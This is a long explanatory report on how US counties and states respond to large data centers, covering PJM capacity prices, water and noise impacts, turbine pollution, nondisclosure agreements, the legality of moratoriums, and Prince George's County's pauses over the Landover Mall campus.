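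Hundreds of pauses together could matter more, because they could change PJM's demand forecast. In an August letter to PJM, *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026), Lapp's office argued that the "adverse and worsening climate for local approvals" could significantly reduce the data center demand in the next forecast. The office also noted that Exelon had cut its estimate of "high probability" projects from 18 GW to 11 GW since the end of 2025. That 7 GW cut is slightly larger than the entire shortfall in the July auction, though local opposition may explain only part of the cut.

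For this to lower bills, PJM has to use the new forecast, which it usually finishes in February. Its next auction, for 2029/30, is on December 9, 2026. The market monitor and state consumer advocates have urged PJM to delay the auction (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*), but PJM's board refused. Advocates from Maryland and four other states then asked FERC to postpone it and order a separate auction for data centers (Focal News, 2026, *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*).

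PJM's board has reasonable arguments for going ahead with the auction. It set the date in November 2024 and says a change days beforehand would disrupt the market. The price cap still applies. The board also warns that leaving data centers out could lead PJM to buy too little capacity, which would make the grid less reliable if they do open. The advocates answer that PJM would still have two and a half years to hold the auction before the delivery year starts.

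Events have given some support to Lapp's case for delay. On July 31, PJM asked FERC to let it make a special purchase of 6,831 MW to cover the shortfall. Lapp's office objected that much of the demand came from data centers that may never open (Inside Climate News, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). In September, FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM put off the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). Regulators can therefore change who pays while projects are waiting, but FERC made this decision and counties had no vote in it.

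AEP Ohio could do more with its pause than a county can, because the utility controlled grid connections across central Ohio and could propose new rates itself. Prince George's County can only hold back projects within its borders while others decide on rates. If the December auction goes ahead as planned, PJM will have set capacity prices through May 2030, nearly two years after the county's pause is due to end.

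## Water, noise and the lack of public input

A county has little influence over PJM's capacity price but more over the pipes, fans and generators inside its borders. Residents complain about all three, and often about how late they heard of a project.

### How a data center uses water

Operators remove the heat from servers in two stages. First, air or liquid carries the heat away from the chips. A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid, so this stage uses almost no water. Then a cooling tower or a dry cooler releases the heat outside the building. A cooling tower does this by evaporating water, while a dry cooler uses fans to blow outdoor air over pipes and evaporates nothing. Many newer sites use dry coolers for most of the year and add evaporation on hot days.

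A developer can accurately call a site closed-loop even if it evaporates a lot of water in summer. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1-gigawatt campus under construction in Lebanon, Indiana. The operator says the cooling system recirculates the same water, but has also reserved 8 million gallons a day for the hottest weather.

Operators usually report water use as liters evaporated per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity that the computers use. Han and colleagues cite a large operator whose evaporatively cooled sites averaged 1.55 liters per kWh in 2024. Computers drawing a constant 100 MW use 2.4 million kWh a day, so cooling them at that rate evaporates 3.72 million liters a day, or about 983,000 gallons. Companies that mainly use dry coolers with some evaporation report 0.1 to 0.2 liters per kWh. At 0.15 liters, cooling the same computers evaporates 360,000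 liters a day, or about 95,000 gallons.

The local utility has to supply more water than a data center evaporates on an average day. About a quarter of the water the center takes in goes down the drain instead of evaporating, and the utility also has to meet demand on the hottest day. Han and colleagues estimate that use on that day is about 2.2 times the average for cooling towers and 6.5 times the average for dry coolers with evaporative assistance.

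| Daily water for 100 MW of computers | Cooling towers (1.55 liters per kWh) | Dry coolers with evaporation on hot days (0.15 liters per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporated, average day | 983,000 gallons | 95,000 gallons |
| Taken from the utility, average day | 1.31 million gallons | 127,000 gallons |
| Taken from the utility, hottest day | 2.9 million gallons | 820,000 gallons |

The second system uses about a tenth as much water as the first over a year, but more than a quarter as much on the hottest day. The utility has to build enough capacity to meet demand on that day.

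In March 2026, Norwalk, Iowa, a city of about 15,000 people, had 650,000 gallons of water a day in reserve for new industrial users. The site with dry coolers would stay well within that reserve on an average day but exceed it on the hottest day, and the site with cooling towers would exceed it all year. These estimates of the sites' water use are rough. Newer AI servers tolerate warmer coolant, which could cut the dry-cooler site's peak to around 500,000 gallons a day. In a hot climate, 100 MW of evaporative cooling could need more than 5 million.

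### Is there enough water?

Data centers use little of the country's water over a year, as the industry's defenders say. Han and colleagues project that they will take 0.6% to 1.1% of the water that US public systems withdraw in 2030, even if they become no more efficient. But utilities can't easily move water over long distances, so a county that is short can't rely on plentiful water in another state. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked in 2025 for about 6 million gallons a day, which the existing system could not provide.

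Data centers rely mostly on drinking water from the local utility. Their water use is often compared with that of golf courses, which use a great deal in total but get only 7% to 9% of it from municipal drinking water.

Companies also offer to pay for new pipes and treatment plants. In Leesburg, Virginia, one agreed to pay $25 million for improvements that would supply its campus with about 640,000 gallons a day. Such payments resolve the complaint about cost where the contract covers the whole upgrade. Newton County's upgrades, which also serve other growth, could raise water rates by 33% over two years unless the county finds outside funding. New supply also takes time. The Lebanon campus may not be able to run at full capacity until its water arrives in 2031.

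A town can protect its water by requiring dry coolers, but these use more electricity. According to company disclosures collected by Han and colleagues, cooling with water instead of air can cut a site's power use by 25% to 35%, especially in summer, when the grid is most strained. In PJM, the extra summer demand from dry coolers would add to the peak that determines how much capacity customers have to buy.

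Many data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, already use dry coolers, which save water but put more load on the grid. The county's data centers together took at most 10.9 million gallons a day from the main local utility in 2024. Han and colleagues estimate that they would need 20 to 50 million gallons a day if they all switched to evaporative cooling. The utility had less than 30 million to spare in 2022, so limited supply is part of the reason the data centers use little water.

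### Noise and the limits of decibel readings

Most of the constant noise comes from chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, and from the fans that push heat outdoors. Transformers hum too. Backup diesel generators can be louder, but they normally run only during tests and power cuts.

An increase of 10 decibels (dB) means ten times as much sound energy, and people hear it as roughly twice as loud. In open air, sound from a small source drops by about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. A machine that produces 60 dB at 50 meters would produce about 54 dB at 100 meters and 48 dB at 200.

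Real equipment doesn't follow the 6 dB rule exactly. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026) reports that consultants at a Microsoft site near Sydney, Australia, measured an enclosed backup generator at 75 to 77 dB from 1 meter away and 52 to 58 dB from 20 to 60 meters away. The rule predicts about 50 dB at 20 meters and 40 dB at 60. The sound probably fell more slowly because it came from the whole surface of a large machine. The number of machines also affects the noise level, since ten identical fans are 10 dB louder than one.

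Most local noise limits use A-weighted decibels, or dB(A), which discount low tones because human ears are less sensitive to them. The frequency of a fan's main tone in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, is the number of blades times the revolutions per minute, divided by 60. A six-blade fan at 1,180 revolutions per minute hums at 118 Hz. A-weighting subtracts about 17 dB at that frequency, so a 65 dB hum counts as only 48 dB(A). Low tones also travel farther and pass more easily over barriers and through house walls.

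In one of the best-documented noise cases, residents of the Great Oak subdivision in Prince William County, Virginia, next to several Amazon data centers, recorded up to 65 dB(A) at night. New fan equipment then cut the noise by about 10 dB, to between 48 and 55 dB(A). Residents still found strong tones at 70 to 130 Hz, and the county moved toward limits on particular frequencies. In Loudoun County, a supervisor's meter showed 51 to 53 dB(A) at the edge of a home's lot near a data center that runs on gas turbines. Those readings were within the local limit of 55 dB(A), but residents complained of a hum and vibration.

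Operators respond that they meet local limits and fix problems when neighbors report them. Great Oak shows that repairs can make a real difference, but also that the hum may remain even when the dB(A) reading falls. In April 2026, Microsoft acknowledged a humming sound at its Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. On June 18, it wrote in *Update on our investigation of humming sound at our Mount Pleasant datacenter* (2026) that several neighbors and its independent monitoring had confirmed that its changes "fully resolved the issue". About two weeks later, three residents of neighboring Sturtevant filed a class action over the noise (Redman, 2026, *Sturtevant residents file class action suit over Microsoft data center noise*). The suit is one of at least six in the US over data center noise and related harms in 2026, according to *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local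 ordinances* (Freedman, 2026).

The Sturtevant residents say that dB(A) readings leave out much of the hum, which they describe as "low-frequency infrasound", Wisconsin Public Radio reported. They are largely right about the readings, although A-weighting still counts low tones at a reduced level. "Infrasound" is probably the wrong word, because it means sound below about 20 Hz, which people mostly can't hear, and most of the tones that residents have documented at other sites are between 70 and 140 Hz.

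No one knows how many data centers have this problem. Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed noise measurements at any named US hyperscale site. Many of the readings come from residents' own meters, and researchers rarely hear about quiet sites because nobody complains about them. Bray and Dominici also found no peer-reviewed study of data center noise and health. Research on low-frequency noise from other sources consistently links it to annoyance, but the evidence that it affects sleep is weaker.

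### Generators, turbines and air pollution

*Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) estimates that each backup generator runs for 50 to 150 hours a year for testing. Testing ten 2.5 MW diesel generators would emit about 12 metric tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A 100 MW site would need at least 40 of them for backup, which would emit about 48 tons. These generators can add noticeably to pollution in a city that already has a smog problem, even though, as developers point out, they are idle most of the time.

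Gas turbines that run every day are a bigger concern. Connecting to the grid can take years, so some developers generate their own power in the meantime. In Southaven, Mississippi, a fleet of turbines powers Colossus 2, a data center belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The fleet had reached about 1.5 gigawatts by May 2026. Mississippi let the company run the turbines as temporary mobile equipment, without the emission limits in a normal power plant permit.

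*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used satellite readings to compare the air around the site from April to July 2026 with the same months in the two previous years. Nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometers of the turbines had risen by about half, relative to the surrounding area. None of the other 655 US urban locations checked had such an unusual increase. The increase grew as the company added turbines, and it spread downwind, which makes another cause unlikely.

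About 116,000 people live in the affected area, two-thirds of them across the state line in Tennessee. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about four premature deaths a year, more than 80% of them outside Mississippi. This figure comes from models and is much less certain than the satellite readings. It nearly doubles under an alternative estimate of how harmful the particles are.

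The turbines' temporary status is a weak defense. The company that leases them out expects them to last 25 years, so it can move them from one "temporary" site to the next. Turbines with a catalytic filter emit less than a tenth as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity as those without one, and Mississippi requires the filter at the permanent power plant planned for the same site.

### How residents learn about a project too late

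If zoning allows a data center by right, staff can approve it without a public hearing. Residents near the former Landover Mall in Prince George's County, for example, objected to an approval made without notice. Projects that need a vote get a hearing, but by then officials may have spent months negotiating with the developer under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to share what they learn.

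For *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025), NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies, which can hide who is behind a project. In Virginia, 25 of 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had an NDA, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. North Mankato, Minnesota, agreed to an NDA five minutes after a developer asked for one, the Minnesota Star Tribune found.

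Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) describes the use of NDAs in Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people. State officials signed the first NDAs with the developer, Applied Digital, in December 2024. Members of the local development board signed theirs in January 2026. The board approved the $3.6 billion project on April 23, at a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. Residents were first able to question the company at a town hall in June. Officials told them that an environmental study had found negligible effects, but that the public could not see the study.

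Boyce is one of several such cases. Officials in Claremore, Oklahoma, signed an NDA more than a year before the public announcement, according to The Frontier. Kertscher reported that officials in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, hid a $1 billion Meta project for more than a year. The developer Crusoe told Texas grid officials that it typically begins local outreach after securing land and starting on contracts and financing, The Texas Tribune found. By that stage, changing the site would be expensive.

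Developers give several reasons for secrecy. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said in *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements* (Huangpu, 2026) that land prices can change and competitors can learn a company's plans if word gets out. Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, mainly cites securities law, because a new campus can affect the company's share price and an NDA keeps officials from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. He admits that NDAs feel "sneaky to people". Susan Bourgeois, Louisiana's economic development secretary, argues that companies share more with officials when they have an NDA.

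These are good reasons to keep a buyer's name secret while it negotiates for land, but they don't explain why residents of Boyce couldn't read the environmental study a month after the state had announced the project. NDAs aren't always necessary, either. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, secured a $10 billion data center without any, and published its water and power agreements and the full contract. The mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and the head of the surrounding county's commission say they have never signed one (McFarland, 2026, *Wyoming Local Officials Say They Never Signed Data Center Nondisclosure Agreements*). Microsoft has pledged to stop using NDAs with local governments.

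The effect of an NDA also varies. Larry Padora, a county commissioner in Schuylkill County, Pennsylvania, told Huangpu that one NDA hid only the fact that Amazon would use the site. He discussed the rest of the project with residents. Wisconsin Watch found that officials in DeForest worked on a $12 billion proposal out of public view for months without an NDA. Banning the agreements would therefore not guarantee early notice. Openness doesn't settle every objection either. People in West Feliciana still worry about water, power and noise, but they can check what their officials agreed to.

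### What a zoning rule can fix

Local governments can do the most about noise and late notice. They can end by-right approval, so that a data center needs a hearing and a vote, and require the developer to name the eventual user beforehand. They can also require larger setbacks from homes and set noise limits that cover low frequencies as well as dB(A). Jackson and Bernard recommend that the limits also take account of how constant the sound is. Indianapolis drafted its own data center standards. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause is only useful if officials spend it gathering information. For example, a county could measure the noise from its existing data centers, at night and with proper instruments, before choosing a limit.

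Rules on cooling can help too, if the council asks how much water the site would need on the hottest day and not just over the year. It should also ask how much more electricity the site would use with dry coolers. But a zoning rule can't create new water supply, and one county's rules can't fully protect a source it shares with others, such as the Mahomet Aquifer in Illinois.

Air pollution is harder to control locally. A county may be able to restrict where operators put generators and when they test them, but state and federal regulators usually set emission limits. People in Memphis who breathe the exhaust from Southaven have no vote on Southaven's zoning. New zoning standards may also exempt data centers that are already running, including the ones that prompted the complaints.

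A city or county can refuse to sign NDAs, but its refusal does not bind state agencies. A local ban might not have applied in Boyce, because the state created the board that approved the project there. In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned NDAs for data center projects handled by the agencies he oversees.

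## What a moratorium says and what makes it lawful

New rules on noise, cooling and public hearings take months to write, and a developer who applies in the meantime can often build under the old ones. A moratorium holds applications back until the new rules are ready. But a court can strike it down if the local government lacked the power to adopt it, skipped a required step or cannot show why it was needed.

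### The clauses of a moratorium

Rural Wabash County, in northern Indiana, adopted a short moratorium in August 2026. The table compares its text, *An Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium*, with the 348 texts that Bommarito analyzed in April, most of them about data centers.

| Clause | What it settles | Wabash County | Bommarito's 348 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | Why the pause is necessary | The zoning ordinance has no data center rules | 24% have detailed findings, 25% have none |
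| Definition | Which buildings it covers | Structures used primarily to store, manage, process and transmit digital data | 59% have no definition |
| Scope | Which approvals stop, and where | All applications and permits, in every zoning district | 22% stop all approvals |
| Duration | When it ends | After 18 months or when new rules pass, whichever is sooner | 13.5% end this way, 8% have no end date |
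| Exemptions | Which projects may continue | None | 77% have none |
| Waiver | How a developer can ask for an exception | None | 6% have one |
| Study plan | Who will write the new rules, and by when | None | 65% state an intent to study |

Findings are the facts a council gives as its reasons. Judges treat them as the main evidence of why it acted. Wabash County's only real finding is that its zoning ordinance has no data center rules, which the county calls a defect. The county mentions no harm, such as noise or strain on the water supply.

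Thin findings are riskiest where state law specifies what the council must find. California requires a finding of a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and a developer is challenging Imperial County's pause, arguing that local opposition is not such a threat, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

Wabash County's paperwork has another weakness. Its plan commission, which advises on zoning, held a hearing on August 6 and passed a resolution meant to recommend the pause. The title refers to data centers, but the final paragraph recommends a moratorium on carbon sequestration projects, probably because someone reused an older document. A court might overlook the mistake, but a developer could argue that the commission never recommended the pause the county adopted. Bommarito writes that procedural defects are the most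 common reason courts invalidate moratoriums.

If a moratorium doesn't define "data center," a developer can argue that its project is a "colocation center" instead, or that the law is too vague to enforce. Wabash County makes relabeling harder by describing what the building does and listing server farms and AI training as examples. But it sets no minimum size, so the pause could also cover a small building that a local company uses for its own servers. Montgomery County, Maryland, applies its 25 MW threshold to the combined demand of a group of facilities, as S&P Global reported, so a developer can't avoid it by splitting a campus into smaller buildings.

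The scope clause should cover pending applications, because a ban on accepting new ones leaves staff free to approve those already filed. Wabash County therefore also stopped processing and approvals. State law may also set a deadline for deciding an application. Lordstown, Ohio, suspended those deadlines in its ordinance, but only about 4% of the moratorium texts do so. Without that suspension, a developer could argue that the pause forces officials to miss a deadline they have no power to ignore.

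A moratorium without exemptions gives a developer who already has a permit a reason to sue, though it doesn't cancel vested rights. A waiver reduces the risk of a lawsuit by letting officials make an exception in a hard case. New Orleans has the most detailed waiver process in the sample. A developer pays $1,000 to appeal, and the city has 120 days to decide using six standards.

A promise to study data centers is also weaker support for a moratorium than a plan with tasks and dates. In *Almquist v. Town of Marshan* (1976), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a town must act in good faith, limit the length of its moratorium and proceed promptly with the study. North Carolina forbids an extension unless the local government has taken all reasonable steps to finish the work. Wabash County's pause may therefore become harder to defend if the county has no draft rules in a year.

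Bommarito's percentages probably make the drafting look worse than it is. Some of the 348 entries are proposals, and some come from meeting minutes or news reports, which can omit clauses in the full ordinance. Bommarito identifies the legal form, such as an ordinance or a resolution, for only 53% of the entries. Still, the full text of Wabash County's ordinance has no exemptions, waiver or study plan.

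### Where the power comes from

Every state has "police power", a general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. States delegate part of it to cities and counties through enabling laws, most of which follow a model that the US Commerce Department published in the 1920s. A city or county then uses that power to adopt an ordinance.

An ordinance is void if the state never delegated the power to adopt it, even if the reasons for it are good. Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium after two weeks, when a developer argued in federal court that Texas counties generally lack zoning authority.

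The US Supreme Court approved zoning in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty Co.* (1926), a case from Ohio. Justice George Sutherland reasoned that a land use can be harmless in one location and a nuisance in another, "like a pig in the parlor instead of the barnyard". If reasonable people could disagree about whether a zoning rule is valid, the rule's validity is "fairly debatable", and judges must defer to the local government. A challenger has to show that the rule is clearly arbitrary and has no substantial relation to public welfare.

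Most data center moratoriums should pass that test easily. A council can reasonably treat a data center differently from a warehouse because it uses far more electricity and its cooling equipment runs all night. But judges defer to the council only on policy, and they don't excuse a missing hearing or the wrong kind of document.

Whether a moratorium requires an ordinance depends on the state. In *Simpkins v. City of Gaffney* (1993), a South Carolina appeals court invalidated a moratorium on building permits because the council had adopted it by a simple motion. South Carolina requires an ordinance because a moratorium suspends rules that the council adopted by ordinance. Georgia's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems, Inc.* (2001), and many Georgia counties have used resolutions, which are less formal. A moratorium copied from one of those resolutions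 could be void in another state.

### When a pause becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A regulation can count as a taking if it restricts the owner too severely. The government then owes the owner money, even if it had the power to adopt the regulation.

Two earlier Supreme Court decisions seemed to put moratoriums at risk. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the Court held that the government must pay for a taking even if it is temporary. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), it held that a rule that permanently removes all economic use of land is automatically a taking. Landowners could combine the two and argue that a moratorium removes all use for a time, so the government must pay for that time.

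The Court rejected this argument in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had halted development near Lake Tahoe for about 32 months, under two successive moratoriums, while it wrote a plan. More than 2,000 property owners sued. The justices held 6-3 that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking, because a court has to consider the property's value over its whole life, including the years after the pause.

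For example, suppose a site would be worth $10 million if its owner could build today, and investors expect a return of 8% a year. Waiting 18 months reduces its present value to about $8.9 million, a loss of 11%. The owner loses all use of the land during those 18 months, but under *Tahoe-Sierra* courts should look at the 11% loss instead. The real loss could be larger if the developer loses its customer because of the wait.

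Courts then apply the three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978):

- **Economic impact.** A longer pause does more harm.
- **Investment-backed expectations.** A developer who bought land and paid for engineering because the zoning allowed a data center has a stronger claim than one who only has an option on a field. New Orleans asks about these expectations in its appeal process.
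- **Character of the government's action.** A pause on all data centers in a county is easier to defend than one that targets a single project.

Owners rarely win under *Penn Central*. Bommarito considers a pause of 6 to 18 months strongly defensible if officials use the time to plan. But the *Tahoe-Sierra* majority suggested that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism", so the 18-month pause in Wabash County and the two-year pause in Prince George's County need more justification than Hillsboro's 120 days. All three are well short of the 32-month moratorium in *Tahoe-Sierra*.

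A developer can also claim unequal treatment. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a single owner can bring such a claim if officials treated her differently from similar owners without a rational reason. A county risks this claim if it approves one data center and then adopts a moratorium as soon as a second developer applies. Many pauses begin as a reaction to one project, so the county should explain in its findings why it needs to pause the whole category.

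### What each state allows

Bommarito surveyed all 50 states and found 13 with a law that expressly authorizes local moratoriums and sets out how to adopt them. Another five, including Texas, have more limited provisions. In most other states, local governments rely on their general zoning power or home rule, and judges decide whether a pause is reasonable.

| State | How long a pause can last | Main condition |
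|---|---|---|
| California | 45 days, with extensions up to two years in total | Four-fifths vote and a finding of an immediate threat |
| Oregon | 120 days, then renewals of six months | Written findings of a "compelling need" |
| Washington | Six months, or a year with a work plan; renewable | Hearing within 60 days of adoption |
| Wisconsin | One year, plus one six-month extension | Public hearing; county boards cannot use the law |
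| North Carolina | No fixed limit, but the length must be reasonable | Statement of the problem, the alternatives and the planned work |
| New Jersey | Six months | A health professional must certify an imminent danger |
| Pennsylvania and Virginia | No general power to pause | The state supreme courts found no authority for moratoriums |

These rules cover only the most relevant kind of moratorium in each state. Oregon, for instance, has a separate procedure for shortages of public facilities. The state limits explain some of the odd lengths of this summer's moratoriums. Hillsboro's 120 days, with an optional six-month extension, match Oregon's law, and the 45-day ordinance that El Monte copied from Montebello matches California's.

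The total of 13 is slightly too high. It includes Indiana, but according to Bommarito's own state tables, that state's law covers only electricity-generation projects and caps a pause at one year. Wabash County did not cite that law. It followed Indiana's ordinary procedure for zoning changes, which may explain why it felt free to choose 18 months.

Local governments often go further than the courts have clearly allowed. The 12-month moratoriums that Northville and Sterling Heights adopted aren't necessarily unlawful, but no Michigan appeals court has upheld one longer than six months.

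In *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that the state's planning code does not let a municipality halt development while it revises its zoning. Virginia's rule is older and has shaped how the state, the largest data center market in the world, regulates the industry.

### Why Loudoun County ended by-right approval

In 1974, Fairfax County, Virginia, adopted an emergency moratorium on filing site plans and preliminary subdivision plans. The Virginia Supreme Court struck it down in *Board of Supervisors of Fairfax County v. Horne* (1975). Under Dillon's Rule, the county needed authority from the state, and the court found that the state's zoning laws did not authorize a moratorium, either expressly or by implication.

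Two years later, in *Matthews v. Board of Zoning Appeals of Greene County*, the same court found a temporary zoning scheme arbitrary and unreasonable. Greene County had put all its land in one district while it prepared a permanent ordinance with eight. A Virginia county therefore can't necessarily avoid *Horne* by calling a freeze interim zoning.

Loudoun County has more than 250 data centers, according to News From The States' *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom* cites a white paper that found the county did not update its zoning ordinance to match the industry's growth there between 2003 and 2023. As complaints increased, the county told residents that its board "does not have legal authority to impose a blanket data center moratorium".

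Loudoun County changed its approval process instead. On March 18, 2025, the board voted 7-2 to make data centers a special exception, the county's term for a special use, in districts that had allowed them by right (McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*). Each new project now needs a staff review and hearings before the planning commission and the board. Holland & Knight (2025) described the aim as balancing the industry's economic benefits with residents' concerns.

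This has advantages over a moratorium because it has no end date, rests on ordinary zoning power, and still lets the board approve a good project. But the change took more than a year, and the board exempted certain applications from before February 12, 2025. In September 2026, 23 exempted data centers were still unbuilt. Two supervisors wanted to bring them under the new process, but the board delayed the vote because it feared lawsuits, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*.

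The board also began writing detailed standards for new data centers, substations and backup power. Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun BOS approves Phase 2 of data center plan* reported that the target was December 2026 but that the work could run into 2027. By July 2026 the county expected to finish in spring 2027, so the board voted 6-1 that month to study a pause.

In November 2026, Loudoun adopted a moratorium after all. The board voted 7-1, with one abstention, to suspend "legislative" applications (those that need a board vote) for data centers and substations for 12 months, according to EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación* (2026). The board may make exceptions for projects needed to keep the grid reliable.

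That limit is probably how the county hopes to avoid *Horne*. In that case, Fairfax had frozen site plans and subdivision plans, which officials normally have to approve if the plans meet the written standards. Loudoun is postponing decisions that its board makes case by case, and a board that can refuse a special exception has a better argument for delaying one. If the argument holds, the 2025 vote made the 2026 pause possible, because a by-right project would not have come before the board.

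The argument could still fail. An applicant might say that refusing to consider anyone's application for a year is in effect a moratorium. The Data Center Coalition has warned of legal disputes. The pause does not cover projects that staff can approve, so it probably does not apply to the 23 exempted data centers.

### How Front Royal and Warren County could adopt a pause

*Horne* also binds the town of Front Royal and surrounding Warren County. They adopted a moratorium in June 2026, and Venable gives no legal basis for it. An emergency like the water crisis in which Virginia Beach delayed building permits might have provided one, but Venable mentions no emergency in Front Royal.

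The pause may cover only decisions that need a vote, as Loudoun's does, or it may exceed local power but have gone unchallenged. Officials can keep enforcing an unlawful moratorium until a court stops them, and a developer with no project in the area has little reason to pay for a lawsuit.

Another Virginia county, Fluvanna, had already tried a pause. Bommarito's inventory includes a data center resolution there that began in September 2025 and was due to run until January 2026, even though Bommarito writes that strict Dillon's Rule states like Virginia have seen no moratoriums. A pause that short can easily end before a court rules on it, which makes it useful in practice but doesn't show that the county had the power to adopt it.

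Other Virginia officials have asked the state for help. In August 2026, Kenny Boddye, a supervisor in Prince William County, asked state leaders for explicit authority to defer decisions on data centers and similar projects (Kiser (2026), in *Prince William Supervisor Boddye Seeks Authority to Pause High-Demand Projects*). In November, Roanoke's city council added a two-year moratorium to its requests for the state legislature (Verrelli (2026), in *Two-year data center moratorium is needed*). These requests suggest that many officials doubt they can act alone, although a city might also want a statewide pause so that developers don't move to a neighboring locality.

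More counties are changing their zoning. Prince William's board voted unanimously in September to end automatic data center approvals (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). In Stafford County, officials say a moratorium is not legally possible, but stricter rules may have had much the same effect on new proposals. Potomac Local News' *Stafford County Processes 11 Data Center Applications* reported in June 2026 that the county had received no new applications since September 2025, after it tightened its ordinance and comprehensive plan. It was still reviewing 11 earlier ones.

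## Prince George's County and the Landover Mall campus

Prince George's County, Maryland, can pause development, a power that Virginia's counties mostly lack, and it has done so repeatedly since September 2025. A data center campus planned for the site of the former Landover Mall prompted most of these pauses. But the two-year pause that the council adopted in July 2026 seems to have blocked only approvals that the campus's developers already had or did not need.

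### How the campus got its approvals

On March 16, 2021, the county council held a hearing on a bill about "qualified data centers" and enacted it the same day, according to Prince George's County Council's *Progress of Legislation (Council Bill)* (2021). The word "qualified" comes from a state tax break with low requirements. Nature Forward (2026), an environmental group that opposes the Landover project, says an owner has to create five jobs and invest at least $2 million, or $5 million in some areas.

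The law allowed these data centers in industrial zones and several others, including zones with shopping centers and rural residential land. It made them a by-right use and exempted them from conceptual and detailed site plan reviews. Both reviews had required public hearings, according to the county Data Center Task Force's *Qualified Data Centers in Prince George's County* (2025). When the county switched to a new zoning code in April 2022, it kept by-right approval and, in most zones, the exemption from detailed site plans.

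In August 2023, Lerner Enterprises, a Rockville, Maryland, real estate company, applied to build on the site of Landover Mall, which closed in 2002. County planners approved the project in March 2024, and on October 16 the developers won approval of the final plat, the map that legally creates the lots (Brendel, 2024, *$5B Data Center Campus on Former Landover Mall Footprint Could Break Ground*). Lerner and its partner, The Tower Companies, planned five buildings totaling 4.1 million square feet on about 87 acres, at a cost of around $5 billion. The campus, called Brightseat Tech Park, could draw up to 820 MW.

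Nature Forward says the county's Planning Board approved the project without notice or a chance for the public to comment. This may reflect a flaw in the county's rules more than a mistake by the board. The task force's report says subdivision plans "may require a public hearing", but also that the lack of hearings at that stage leaves residents feeling excluded.

In 2024, the council considered a bill that would have exempted data centers even from preliminary subdivision plans, so many projects could have gone almost straight to permits. The council tabled the bill after residents objected strongly.

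### What residents and the county stood to lose or gain

Apartment complexes, a park, grocery stores and a children's hospital surround the site. Landover has about 26,000 residents, most of them Black or Hispanic, and a median household income of around $70,000, compared with $102,000 statewide. Opponents call the project an environmental injustice because some nearby neighborhoods already have heavy pollution. Maryland's screening tool does not class the site's own census tract as overburdened, but Nature Forward reports that it does class the residential tract just to the west as an environmental justice community.

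The county's main interest is tax revenue. David Iannucci, who led its economic development corporation, told Brendel that this was why he had made attracting data centers a priority. Loudoun County's budget for fiscal year 2025 included more than $670 million in revenue from taxes on data centers' computer equipment alone. But Prince George's might collect less from a similar building, because in 2020 it created an exemption from its own tax on such property, which applies in certain amounts and under certain conditions (Prince George's County Council's *Qualified Data Centers* (2020)).

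The campus would probably bring few permanent jobs for its size. A construction specialist told the task force that a data center project can need up to 1,800 workers during construction but only 75 to 100 permanent staff.

In July 2025, resident Taylor Frazier McCollum started a petition to stop the campus. The Banner reported that the petition had almost 24,000 signatures a year later.

### Ten months of temporary pauses

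The county council responded in September 2025 with a resolution that stopped the planning department from reviewing preliminary subdivision plans that included data centers. The same month, County Executive Aisha Braveboy, who runs the permitting department, ordered its staff to stop accepting or processing permit applications for data centers. Each pause had its own end date, and Braveboy kept extending hers.

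| Date | Who acted | What stopped | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Executive | Permits | December 31, 2025 |
| September 16, 2025 | Council | Preliminary subdivision plans | After 180 days, or when the council passed new rules |
| January 23, 2026 | Executive | Permits | April 30, 2026 |
| May 2026 | Executive | Permits | June 30, 2026 |
| June 29, 2026 | Executive | Permits | September 30, 2026 |
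| July 7, 2026 | Council | Preliminary subdivision plans and detailed site plans | After two years, or when the council passes new rules |

These pauses had gaps. The first hold expired 23 days before Braveboy signed Prince George's County's *Executive Order No. 1* (2026), although the order is worded as an extension from December 31. The council's 180-day pause ended in mid-March 2026, and *Maryland Moratoria*, an online inventory, lists it as expired. A developer could apparently have filed a new subdivision plan at any time from then until July 7.

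### The task force report

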